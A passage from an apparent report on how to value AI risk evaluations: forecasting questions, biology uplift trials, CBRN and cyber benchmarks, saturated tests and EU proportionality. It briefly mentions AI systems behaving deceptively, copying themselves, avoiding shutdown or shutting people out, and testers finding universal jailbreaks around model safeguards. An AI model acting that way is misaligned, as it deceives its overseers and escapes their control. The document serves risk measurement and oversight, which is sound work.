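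The score also does not depend on when the answer arrives. The question of whether AI has caused human extinction scores 100% by definition, but its answer comes too late to help anyone. Long-range questions can have a milder form of this problem. The highest average score from the experts in the study was 14.71%, for a question about whether the world will still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070. An aligned system is, roughly, one that does what its developers intend. The experts' scores averaged 5.9% for questions with dates from 2040 to 2070 and 0.63% for questions with dates up to 2030. A developer who has to decide about a release this year can use neither kind, but a regulator planning for the 2030s could use the questions with dates up to 2030.

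### How much the interviews added

Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so McCaslin and colleagues first had eight superforecasters spend about a minute on each. The superforecasters also rated eight further questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. A second group of raters, who knew the worried experts' views well, stood in for those experts. Thirteen questions, including two from the platforms, went on to a slower survey at about 20 minutes each, and two more interview questions were added later.

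Among questions about events up to 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they scored eleven times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The ninefold difference is the main evidence that asking experts in a structured way produces better questions, but there are reasons to think it is an overestimate.

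The top score in the 2030 group, 3.55%, belongs to the question about AI systems shutting people out, and most of it comes from a single rater. This person put the chance of a yes at only 0.5% but said that a yes would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a score of 25%. Half of this person's estimated extinction risk came from the case where the answer is yes. Without this rater, the question's average would be about 0.5%, and the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third, from 1.2% to about 0.8%. The best question overall, in which AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world responds inadequately, scored 6.34%, which also depends on one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend including such answers because one outlier among eight people may represent a real minority in a larger group.

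How the questions were selected also matters. Most of the interview questions in the slower survey had done well in the quick one, and the same superforecasters took part in both. The platform questions were chosen because many people had forecast on them. To check the effect of filtering by quick ratings, McCaslin and colleagues included two interview questions drawn at random from the lower half of those ratings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, while the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. So interview questions that had not passed the filter were apparently no more informative than popular ones, and quickly rating a large pool of questions from any source might achieve much of the gain.

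The raters' beliefs were also unstable. In July 2023 the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. When seven of them were surveyed again in early 2024, the average was 0.94%, almost entirely because two had raised their estimates about fourfold. None of the study's questions had been resolved in between. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the events of those months or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

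The follow-up survey asked about every combination of answers to four of the highest-scoring questions. The superforecasters would multiply their estimate by 10.7, to about 10%, if all four answers were yes, and by about 0.3 if all four were no. Yes answers to just the two questions about pathogens and mass deaths would raise it to 6.21%. Those two questions would therefore have no decision value for someone with a threshold near 10%, but all four together might. The four lognormal parameters followed the same pattern at K = $1 billion.

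### What the 2030 questions can already test

Most of the near-term questions resolve in 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues propose to survey the raters again. The raters predicted how much each answer would change their beliefs, so a second survey could show whether those predictions were right. Nobody knows whether people are good at conditional forecasts like these. Some of the superforecasters at first broke the rules of probability by rating extinction together with a warning sign as more likely than extinction alone.

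Some of the questions can be answered early. One asks whether a leading laboratory's AI system will behave deceptively, and any of three conditions is enough for a yes. The easiest to meet is that a top laboratory publicly reports deceptive behaviour by one of its own state-of-the-art systems. On a plain reading, laboratories' safety reports have probably met that condition already. If so, researchers could check now whether the raters changed their estimates as they said they would. On average, the superforecasters expected a yes to multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2, and the experts expected it to multiply theirs by 1.1. The experts already thought a yes was twice as likely (66% against 32%), so they would learn less from it.

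The question about deep learning revenue can close early only with a no. A yes requires revenue to at least double over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, so one period of slower growth would be enough for a no.

### Questions that would settle a disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for questions that would bring people with opposed views closer together, using a measure called the value of discrimination. This is two people's current disagreement about U minus the disagreement expected after the question is answered. Disagreement is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, counted in both directions because nobody knows which person is right. The expected disagreement is the average of their disagreement after a yes and after a no, weighted by the chance of each answer. Since the two people may also disagree about the chance of a yes, the average uses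 a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. The value of discrimination is negative if the answer would on average drive them further apart.

Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and sees a 50% chance that the answer to a question will be yes. A yes would raise their estimate to 30%, and a no would lower it to 10%. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise their estimate to 4%, while a no would lower it to 0.25%. Their odds of a yes are 1 and 0.25. The geometric mean of these is 0.5, which is a probability of one in three. On this measure, the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement by 26%. But a yes would widen the gap between their estimates from 19 to 26 percentage points. And if they were deciding together on an action worth taking only above a risk of 5%, the worried person would support it and the sceptic would oppose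 it whatever the answer.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such questions through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 22 participants, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. All the worried participants were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks and the median worried participant spent 31.

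The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 hardly converged. The medians were 25% and 0.10% at the start and 20% and 0.12% at the end, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would move them. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Even so, answering one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median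 pair of participants.

The institute points out that a low figure is expected. If one near-term question could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. Much of their disagreement is also about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance on most economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

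The 22.7-point gap between the two groups does not matter for some decisions. Both groups' final estimates would justify a precaution worth taking at a risk of 0.1%, and many of the sceptics considered their own numbers worryingly high. Neither group would adopt a measure that makes sense only above 30%. The disagreement affects choices with thresholds between the two estimates, such as an expensive pause in development that would be justified at 5%. A question that closes a twentieth of the gap on average may still be valuable to one side if one of its answers would move that side's estimate across the threshold.

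### When nobody has specified a decision

A large advantage of a belief-based score is that it requires no cost of acting or list of options. Forecasting platforms have thousands of users with different choices to make, and a research funder may not know who will use a result or when. For extinction, the cost of the outcome is also disputed, so anyone who wanted a threshold for acting would have to settle that dispute first or choose the threshold arbitrarily.

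The Kullback-Leibler score is also exactly related to decision value. If many decision-makers would suffer the same loss from U but have different thresholds, the question's value at each threshold t can be expressed as a fraction of that loss. Adding up these values over all thresholds, with a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), gives the question's VOI. For the question that scored 9.3%, the value is zero below a threshold of 0.56%, peaks at 1%, and falls back to zero at 5%, and the weighted total is 0.0052. The score is therefore a kind of average decision value for someone who doesn't know which threshold applies.

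This weighting spreads the thresholds evenly on a log-odds scale, so those between 0.1% and 1% get about as much total weight as those between 1% and 10%. This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance about the threshold, but a government that knows its options could easily have a threshold far from where the weight lies.

The connection also makes the score useful for screening out questions. If an answer would leave the probability of U unchanged, it can't affect any decision that depends only on U. The superforecasters gave scores of 0.00% to two platform questions, about AI-made films and language models that play chess. A funder concerned only with extinction could drop both without specifying a decision.

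Because the score depends only on U, it can miss information that matters for a decision. The notes to the Forecasting Research Institute's published code describe a forecaster, Eve, who puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 3%. Eve would still say 3% after learning that a cyberattack had killed or injured at least 100 people, so the cyberattack question scores zero. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals would find that question very useful. The score would also miss research showing that a safeguard costs half as much as people thought, because that changes the threshold for adopting the safeguard but not the probability of catastrophe.

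A reader with a decision in mind can usually convert the forecasts into a decision value. If the current estimate is below the threshold t and a yes answer would raise it above t, the question is worth P(c) × (P(U|c) − t) times the loss. McCaslin and colleagues collected P(c) and P(U|c) for every question they scored and published the survey data. Readers with thresholds of 2% and 10% can each rank the same questions and will probably get different rankings.

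## Uplift trials

An uplift trial gives direct evidence about the chance that a person who attempts a task succeeds, with and without AI. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, this parameter is the laboratory success rate. The participants are volunteers doing harmless versions of the work, so a modeller can't use their results to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic, how many of them the police would stop, or how many people the epidemic would kill. A trial also can't test Righetti's assumption that people would try more often if they expected to succeed.

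### Active Site's laboratory trial

The largest trial so far of novices doing physical laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.)

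The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models before the random assignment, then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

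Three of the five tasks are the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself.

| Task | Success with language models | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
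| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with language models and five without them completed all three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a threefold or larger increase in success from the models of that summer, but they could still have doubled or halved the success rate.

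Added harm depends on the difference between the two rates, which the trial measures more informatively. By a standard method, the interval for 4 in 77 against 5 in 76 is about −10 to +7 percentage points. Righetti's main scenario assumes a trial in which AI enables another 10% of STEM graduates to complete a laboratory task. Active Site's result is evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached that level.

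Nine successes among 153 people still give very little information. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval corresponds to a measurement error with a log-sd of about 0.61. For a modeller whose prior on the factor by which AI multiplies success has a log-sd of 0.8, the trial removes 63% of the log-variance. With the planned success rates, the same number of people would have removed nearly 90%. Preposterior analysis therefore also depends on a guess at the success rate, which was far too high for this trial.

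After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI produces a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85% probability that the effect is positive. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the range for the average novice as 0.69 to 2.4. People with language models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked.

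Whether a probable 1.4-fold increase counts as a finding depends on the purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, to keep weak results from being accepted as discoveries. But a developer has to choose safeguards whether or not a result is significant, and an uncertain estimate is more useful for that choice than a report of "no significant difference".

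The results also give some evidence against the assumption, made in most risk models, that success at one step is independent of success at another. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task, so the virus figure already includes that step. If success at the virus and DNA assembly tasks were independent, about 3% of people with language models and 2% of those without would have managed both. The actual rates were two to three times higher, presumably because the same capable people succeeded at several tasks. The counts are small, but multiplying the separate success rates would have underestimated how many novices complete the whole sequence.

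The 5% figure is also not an estimate of how many novices could make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues left out buying the materials and setting up the laboratory, simplified some of the steps, and did not ask participants to carry out the steps as one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### Why the models helped so little

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits that explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also a cause. The paper, by four researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, is based on a review of the participants' chat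 transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

They looked at DNA assembly, where participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list, a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had requested a mix of correct and incorrect fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. Their success rate at the hands-on part was therefore 41%, compared with the 21% the original count implied.

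If good advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the group would have completed the task instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. A modeller should therefore expect more uplift from a repeat trial than the 2025 result suggests, though no one can know how much more without running it.

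### What forecasters expected and how far they moved

Before the results came out, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions, including how estimates of biological risk would depend on what the trial found. This is preposterior analysis based on people's judgments instead of a formula, and researchers seldom check afterwards how the study affected those people's beliefs. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes both rounds, one before the results and one after. The first included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

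The median forecast was that 27% of people with language models and 12% of people without them would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. The groups of forecasters were small, so this order may be partly due to chance. The forecasters mainly underestimated how hard the tasks are. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded, and a standard interval around that rate runs from 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. But the ratio between the two forecasts, 27 to 12 or 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval for the ratio.

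They also estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, whether deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

Suppose the outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a precaution costing $2.5 billion a year would prevent it completely. A decision-maker who adopted the median forecast would have paid for the precaution before the trial, when the expected harm was $3 billion a year, but not afterwards, when it was $2 billion. The trial would have saved that person $500 million a year in expectation, and it cost only $1.9 million, according to an essay by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). The shift would not have changed the decision of anyone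 whose threshold for taking the precaution was below 0.2% or above 0.3%. It was also small compared with the disagreement between forecasters, since the middle half of their first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

Some of the shift may have had other causes. The forecasters saw each other's predictions as well as the results, and Parry and colleagues think both contributed to the much closer agreement in the second survey. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best should have learned least from it, yet their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. With so few people, this is only weak evidence of other causes. A stricter test would compare the change each person said in advance they would make with the change they actually made.

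### The value of a repeat

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models would change their estimates. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if the repeat found 5% success, 0.7% if 25% of people with language models and 5% of the others succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with language models. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore a little more than double the estimated risk. The increase is probably this small because much of the risk comes from accidents and trained people, and a trial of novices provides little information about either.

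These answers are enough to value a repeat. Take the same $1 trillion loss and a threshold of 0.5%, which corresponds to a precaution that costs $5 billion a year. On current estimates the decision-maker does not pay for it. Assume a 5% chance that the repeat finds fivefold uplift. The estimate would then rise to 0.7%, the precaution would prevent $7 billion of expected harm, and the decision-maker would be $2 billion better off for having it:

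0.05 × (0.007 − 0.005) × $1 trillion = $100 million a year

If the threshold were 1%, the result would leave the decision-maker's estimate below it, and the repeat would be worth nothing. The repeat would regain some value if a more extreme result were possible. For example, a 1% chance of finding 50% success, which would take the estimate to 1.3%, would be worth $30 million a year.

The value of the repeat depends heavily on the assumption that the precaution prevents the whole outbreak. A restriction on an AI system that removed only the increase from 0.3% to 0.7% would prevent $4 billion of expected harm but cost $5 billion, so the decision-maker would still decline it and the repeat would be worth nothing. If the restriction cost $3 billion, the repeat would be worth $50 million.

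The 5% chance is also an assumption. The median forecaster expected 7% success with language models in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, and the middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range shows how much the forecasters differed, not how likely each thought a result of 25% was. They also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis of the models' mistakes. If the chance is 10%, the repeat is worth $200 million a year at the 0.5% threshold.

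### Trials on screen and on paper

Trials that need no laboratory are cheaper and quicker, and their results can be very different from those of laboratory trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI help on three of the four problem sets where the two groups could be compared.

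Most of the models were of the same generation as Active Site's, so a large part of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it. Using 4.16 instead of 1.42 as the factor by which AI multiplies laboratory success would nearly triple the estimated harm. On many of the problem sets, the models alone did better than the novices using them, so trials of beginners may understate what people will achieve once they have learned to use the same model well.

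In other trials, participants plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon ran on a model before its release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 participants, who had little or no education in the relevant science, each received a profile of an imaginary attacker with a target and a budget, which was $7,500 for three of the four kinds of weapon. One group planned with the internet and another with the model. A third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. 67 experts rated the plans without knowing which writers had used the model.

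Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for new plans and revised plans alike. Only the radiological plans met this standard. This result led Amazon directly to train the model against those uses, strengthen its filters and repeat the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. However, the thresholds concern the quality of plans, and nobody had worked out how much a given improvement in a plan would increase expected harm.

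The experts judged at least 19% of the model's instruction to be of expert standard for every kind of weapon, and more than two-thirds for chemical and radiological weapons. But the instruction did not produce material uplift for three of the four kinds. Good answers from a model are evidently not enough to show that people will make better plans with them than with a search engine.

Amazon's trial is reasonably close to Righetti's second test, which was whether a panel would rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. In biology, the experts found no material uplift and put the average chance of mass casualties from a model-assisted plan at 2.6%. That agrees with Active Site's result, but the ratings are themselves expert judgements about plans that nobody will carry out.

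Small trials support much weaker conclusions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either a pre-release version of the language model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to release Beam, since attackers can already use other models. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The data can't support that, because the difference would also be small if both models helped a great deal.

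Evidence from cybersecurity is thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one IT professional new to hacking competitions and compares their results with those of other entrants in a national contest. The study suggests that AI help can let a beginner think about strategy early, but one skilled participant is too few to estimate a success rate for a risk model. Human trials may also be the wrong method here. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network without human help in every completed run. When a model can carry out the whole attack, testing the model alone is more informative about the chance of success than a trial of the person who starts it.

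### Eight weeks against thirty days

Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months after the last session. METR counts four frontier models released while the trial was running. Companies usually deploy a model between a few days and a few weeks after training ends. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An eight-week trial that began 30 days before a model's release would end nearly four weeks after the model came out.

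Fast model releases also complicate the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and recommends fixing the version. Active Site instead gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, on the 28th and 35th days of the study. Adding new models keeps the trial realistic, since people may already have stopped using the older ones, but makes it less clear which models the result describes.

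METR's essay proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with cheaper tests on every model in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so once a team has recruited its participants it can add another model cheaply. The team could also recruit continuously and give each new group the latest models. The main constraint is staff, since four people took more than a year to set up Active Site's trial. At the 0.5% threshold above, each month of delay reduces the value of a repeat trial by about $8 million, more than four times what the first trial cost. A permanent team therefore looks cheap, at least to a decision-maker near that threshold.

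The proposal depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release, as METR's essay acknowledges, so it does not suit models with public weights.

Shorter trials can fit into the window if they measure something narrower. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a computer program, using either the newer model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot concerns how fast AI accelerates AI research, a different risk from bioterrorism, but a biology team could also compare a new model with the previous one if it had already measured the previous one against the internet.

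A trial's results would also stay useful for longer if researchers could predict them from tests on the model alone. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a grant to study how well benchmark scores track real laboratory ability. If the scores track it closely, one trial could inform decisions about many later models.

### The people who do not volunteer

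The people in a trial differ from the people in the risk model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, concludes that recruiting a representative group is probably impossible. It recommends recording who took part and studying how uplift works and how different kinds of people use AI. Amazon's attacker profiles are another partial remedy, but reading a profile of an extremist does not give a paid volunteer the extremist's patience or recklessness.

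We can estimate how much a trial loses by testing volunteers instead of attackers in the same way as we estimate the ageing of results between models. Suppose volunteers' uplift and attackers' uplift have a correlation of 0.7 on a log scale. A trial that resolves 63% of the log-variance for volunteers then resolves 0.7² × 63%, or 31%, for attackers. In the invented four-parameter example, the trial's value drops from $12.0 million to $5.3 million a year. A larger trial would recover little of the loss, because even a perfect measurement of volunteers would resolve only 49% for attackers.

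Uplift is harder to measure for trained attackers. In Righetti's model, people with doctorates in laboratory biology still account for about a fifth of the risk with AI, but Active Site's trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' relevant experience. In its essay, METR warns that trials of expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and dangerous work needs closer supervision. For now, modellers have to rely on expert judgement for the uplift to trained attackers.

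## Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation needs no volunteers, usually costs far less than an uplift trial and can finish before a model's release. But its result is less direct evidence of harm, because someone still has to judge what a benchmark score means for an attacker. Murray and colleagues hope to make this judgement precise enough that a modeller could infer from a score, with 90% confidence, that a model's expected damage exceeds, say, $1 billion a year.

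### From a benchmark score to a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used expert judgment to turn AI benchmark results into risk estimates for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group gets into a large American company through targeted emails, installs malware and steals data or money. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of developing and deploying the malware without AI.

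The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, each with a record of how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and showed them to cybersecurity experts in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a language model could solve and estimated the chance that a group using that model would succeed with its malware. They had only 15 minutes per task, including the usual discussion and revision.

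Experts in a study by Murray and colleagues estimated that the models of late 2024 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. Of the nine experts who took part, two left after an hour, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question, so the estimates for the hardest tasks come from five people. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

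The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought competition tasks were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware development, where many problems interact. On the task that had taken humans 42 minutes, group A's final estimates averaged 41.5% and group B's 27.7%. Over the 25% baseline, those are uplifts of 16.5 and 2.7 percentage points, a sixfold difference. Group A's estimate of uplift rose only about fivefold between the 7-minute task and the 42-minute task. A modeller would therefore learn no more from finding out which of these two tasks a model can solve than from finding out which group is right.

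Murray and colleagues conclude that building more competition tasks won't help. They recommend evaluations that resemble the attack step more closely, combinations of tests whose weaknesses are independent, and research into why experts disagree about what a test shows.

The same advice follows from the EVSI formula. In the four-parameter example, uplift has a log-sd of 0.8. Suppose that a perfectly accurate score would reduce this only to 0.7, because experts would still disagree about what the score means. The benchmark would resolve 1 − 0.49/0.64 = 23% of the log-variance and be worth $3.6 million a year, compared with $15.1 million for the 200-person trial. Adding more tasks of the same kind can't raise the benchmark's value, because the score is already assumed to be perfectly accurate.

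The benchmark can still be the better purchase. Suppose it costs $100,000 and is ready on the day of release, while the trial costs $5 million and takes six months. If the system stays in use for eight months, the trial's result is useful for only two of them. After costs, the trial loses $2.5 million and the benchmark gains $2.3 million. The trial is the better purchase only if the system stays in use for more than about 13 months.

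### A virology test that models passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey that Righetti drew on, which made a similar link in biology. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how 13 possible findings about language models would change their answer. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

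According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect an AI model to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

One odd result suggests that the link between score and risk is loose. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 1.5% if AI scored well on a written test. Making the virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions about laboratory problems. The experts may have thought that a model with that score would also help trained people, or the medians of separate questions may be too noisy to compare.

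Later forecasts also failed to follow the survey. Parry and colleagues collected their first predictions after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median forecaster still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. It was a different panel, and some of its members may have counted on safeguards. But the gap matters to anyone who uses conditional forecasts to value an evaluation. Take the $1 trillion outbreak and the 0.5% threshold used earlier to value a repeat of Active Site's trial, and a 10% prior chance that a model matches the virologists. On the experts' answers, the comparison was worth

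0.1 × (0.015 − 0.005) × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If a match in fact leaves people's estimates near 0.3%, it was worth nothing.

Developers meanwhile strengthened their safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system. Developers may have had reasons for this work other than one virology score.

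In the survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. AI companies can adopt only the first two of these safeguards themselves.

Safeguards also change the value of further testing. Once a developer applies the same protections to all its leading models, another virology test could change that decision only if the score were low enough to justify lifting the protections.

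### When every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, whether or not the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost $100 million, and restricting any model costs $50 million. The expected loss from releasing is $20 million, so the developer releases.

The developer could run a test that 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones pass. A model passes if it shows the worrying ability. The probability of a pass is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and a pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 0.18/0.22, or 82%. The developer would then restrict the model, at an expected cost of 0.22 × $50 million = $11 million. There is also a 2% chance that a dangerous model fails the test and is released, which adds $2 million. The total expected cost is $13 million, compared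 with $20 million without the test, so the test is worth $7 million. Perfect information would be worth $10 million.

If the test is so easy that 100% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. The developer releases the model whatever the result, so the test is worth $0.

The value disappears long before that point. Each dangerous model that the test catches saves $50 million, and each safe model that it flags costs $50 million. With a the share of dangerous models that pass and b the share of safe ones, the value in millions of dollars is

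0.2 × 50a − 0.8 × 50b = 10a − 40b

or zero if this is negative.

| Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 82% | 7 |
| 95% | 10% | 70% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 20% | 56% | 2 |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 95% | 21% | 0 |

Once a quarter of safe models pass, the test is useless to this developer, although three-quarters of safe models still fail it.

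In biology, comparison with human experts no longer distinguishes many models from one another. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which also covers laboratory troubleshooting, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores between 48.3% and 61% for 13 models, against 31% for human experts. The models still miss many questions, but all 13 beat the experts. AISI had already found, after testing more than 30 models, that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). A developer could raise the pass mark, but would then need a new estimate of what the higher mark means for an attacker. For the cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's researchers looked for benchmarks with tasks they could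 rank by difficulty. They also wanted unsaturated benchmarks, so that the risk models would cover abilities beyond those of current systems.

A saturated test still has some value for a developer who restricts by default. If restricting cost only $15 million, the developer in the example would restrict without any test. Since every dangerous model passes the saturated test, a model that fails it must be safe. The model has a 4% chance of failing, which would save the developer $15 million, so the test is worth $600,000.

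### How much testing a regulator can demand

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025. However, under the EU's principle of proportionality, the regulator can't demand every test that might be informative. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), a paper in *Science* by European AI Office staff and outside researchers, works out what the principle means for evaluations. The principle has three parts, each with a rough counterpart in ENBS.

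An evaluation must first be suitable, meaning it gives at least a minimum of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues list four criteria: it should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A saturated test fails on sensitivity. The corresponding requirement in value-of-information analysis is that the expected value of sample information (EVSI) be above zero. This is stricter, because a test can meet all four criteria and still have no bearing on any decision.

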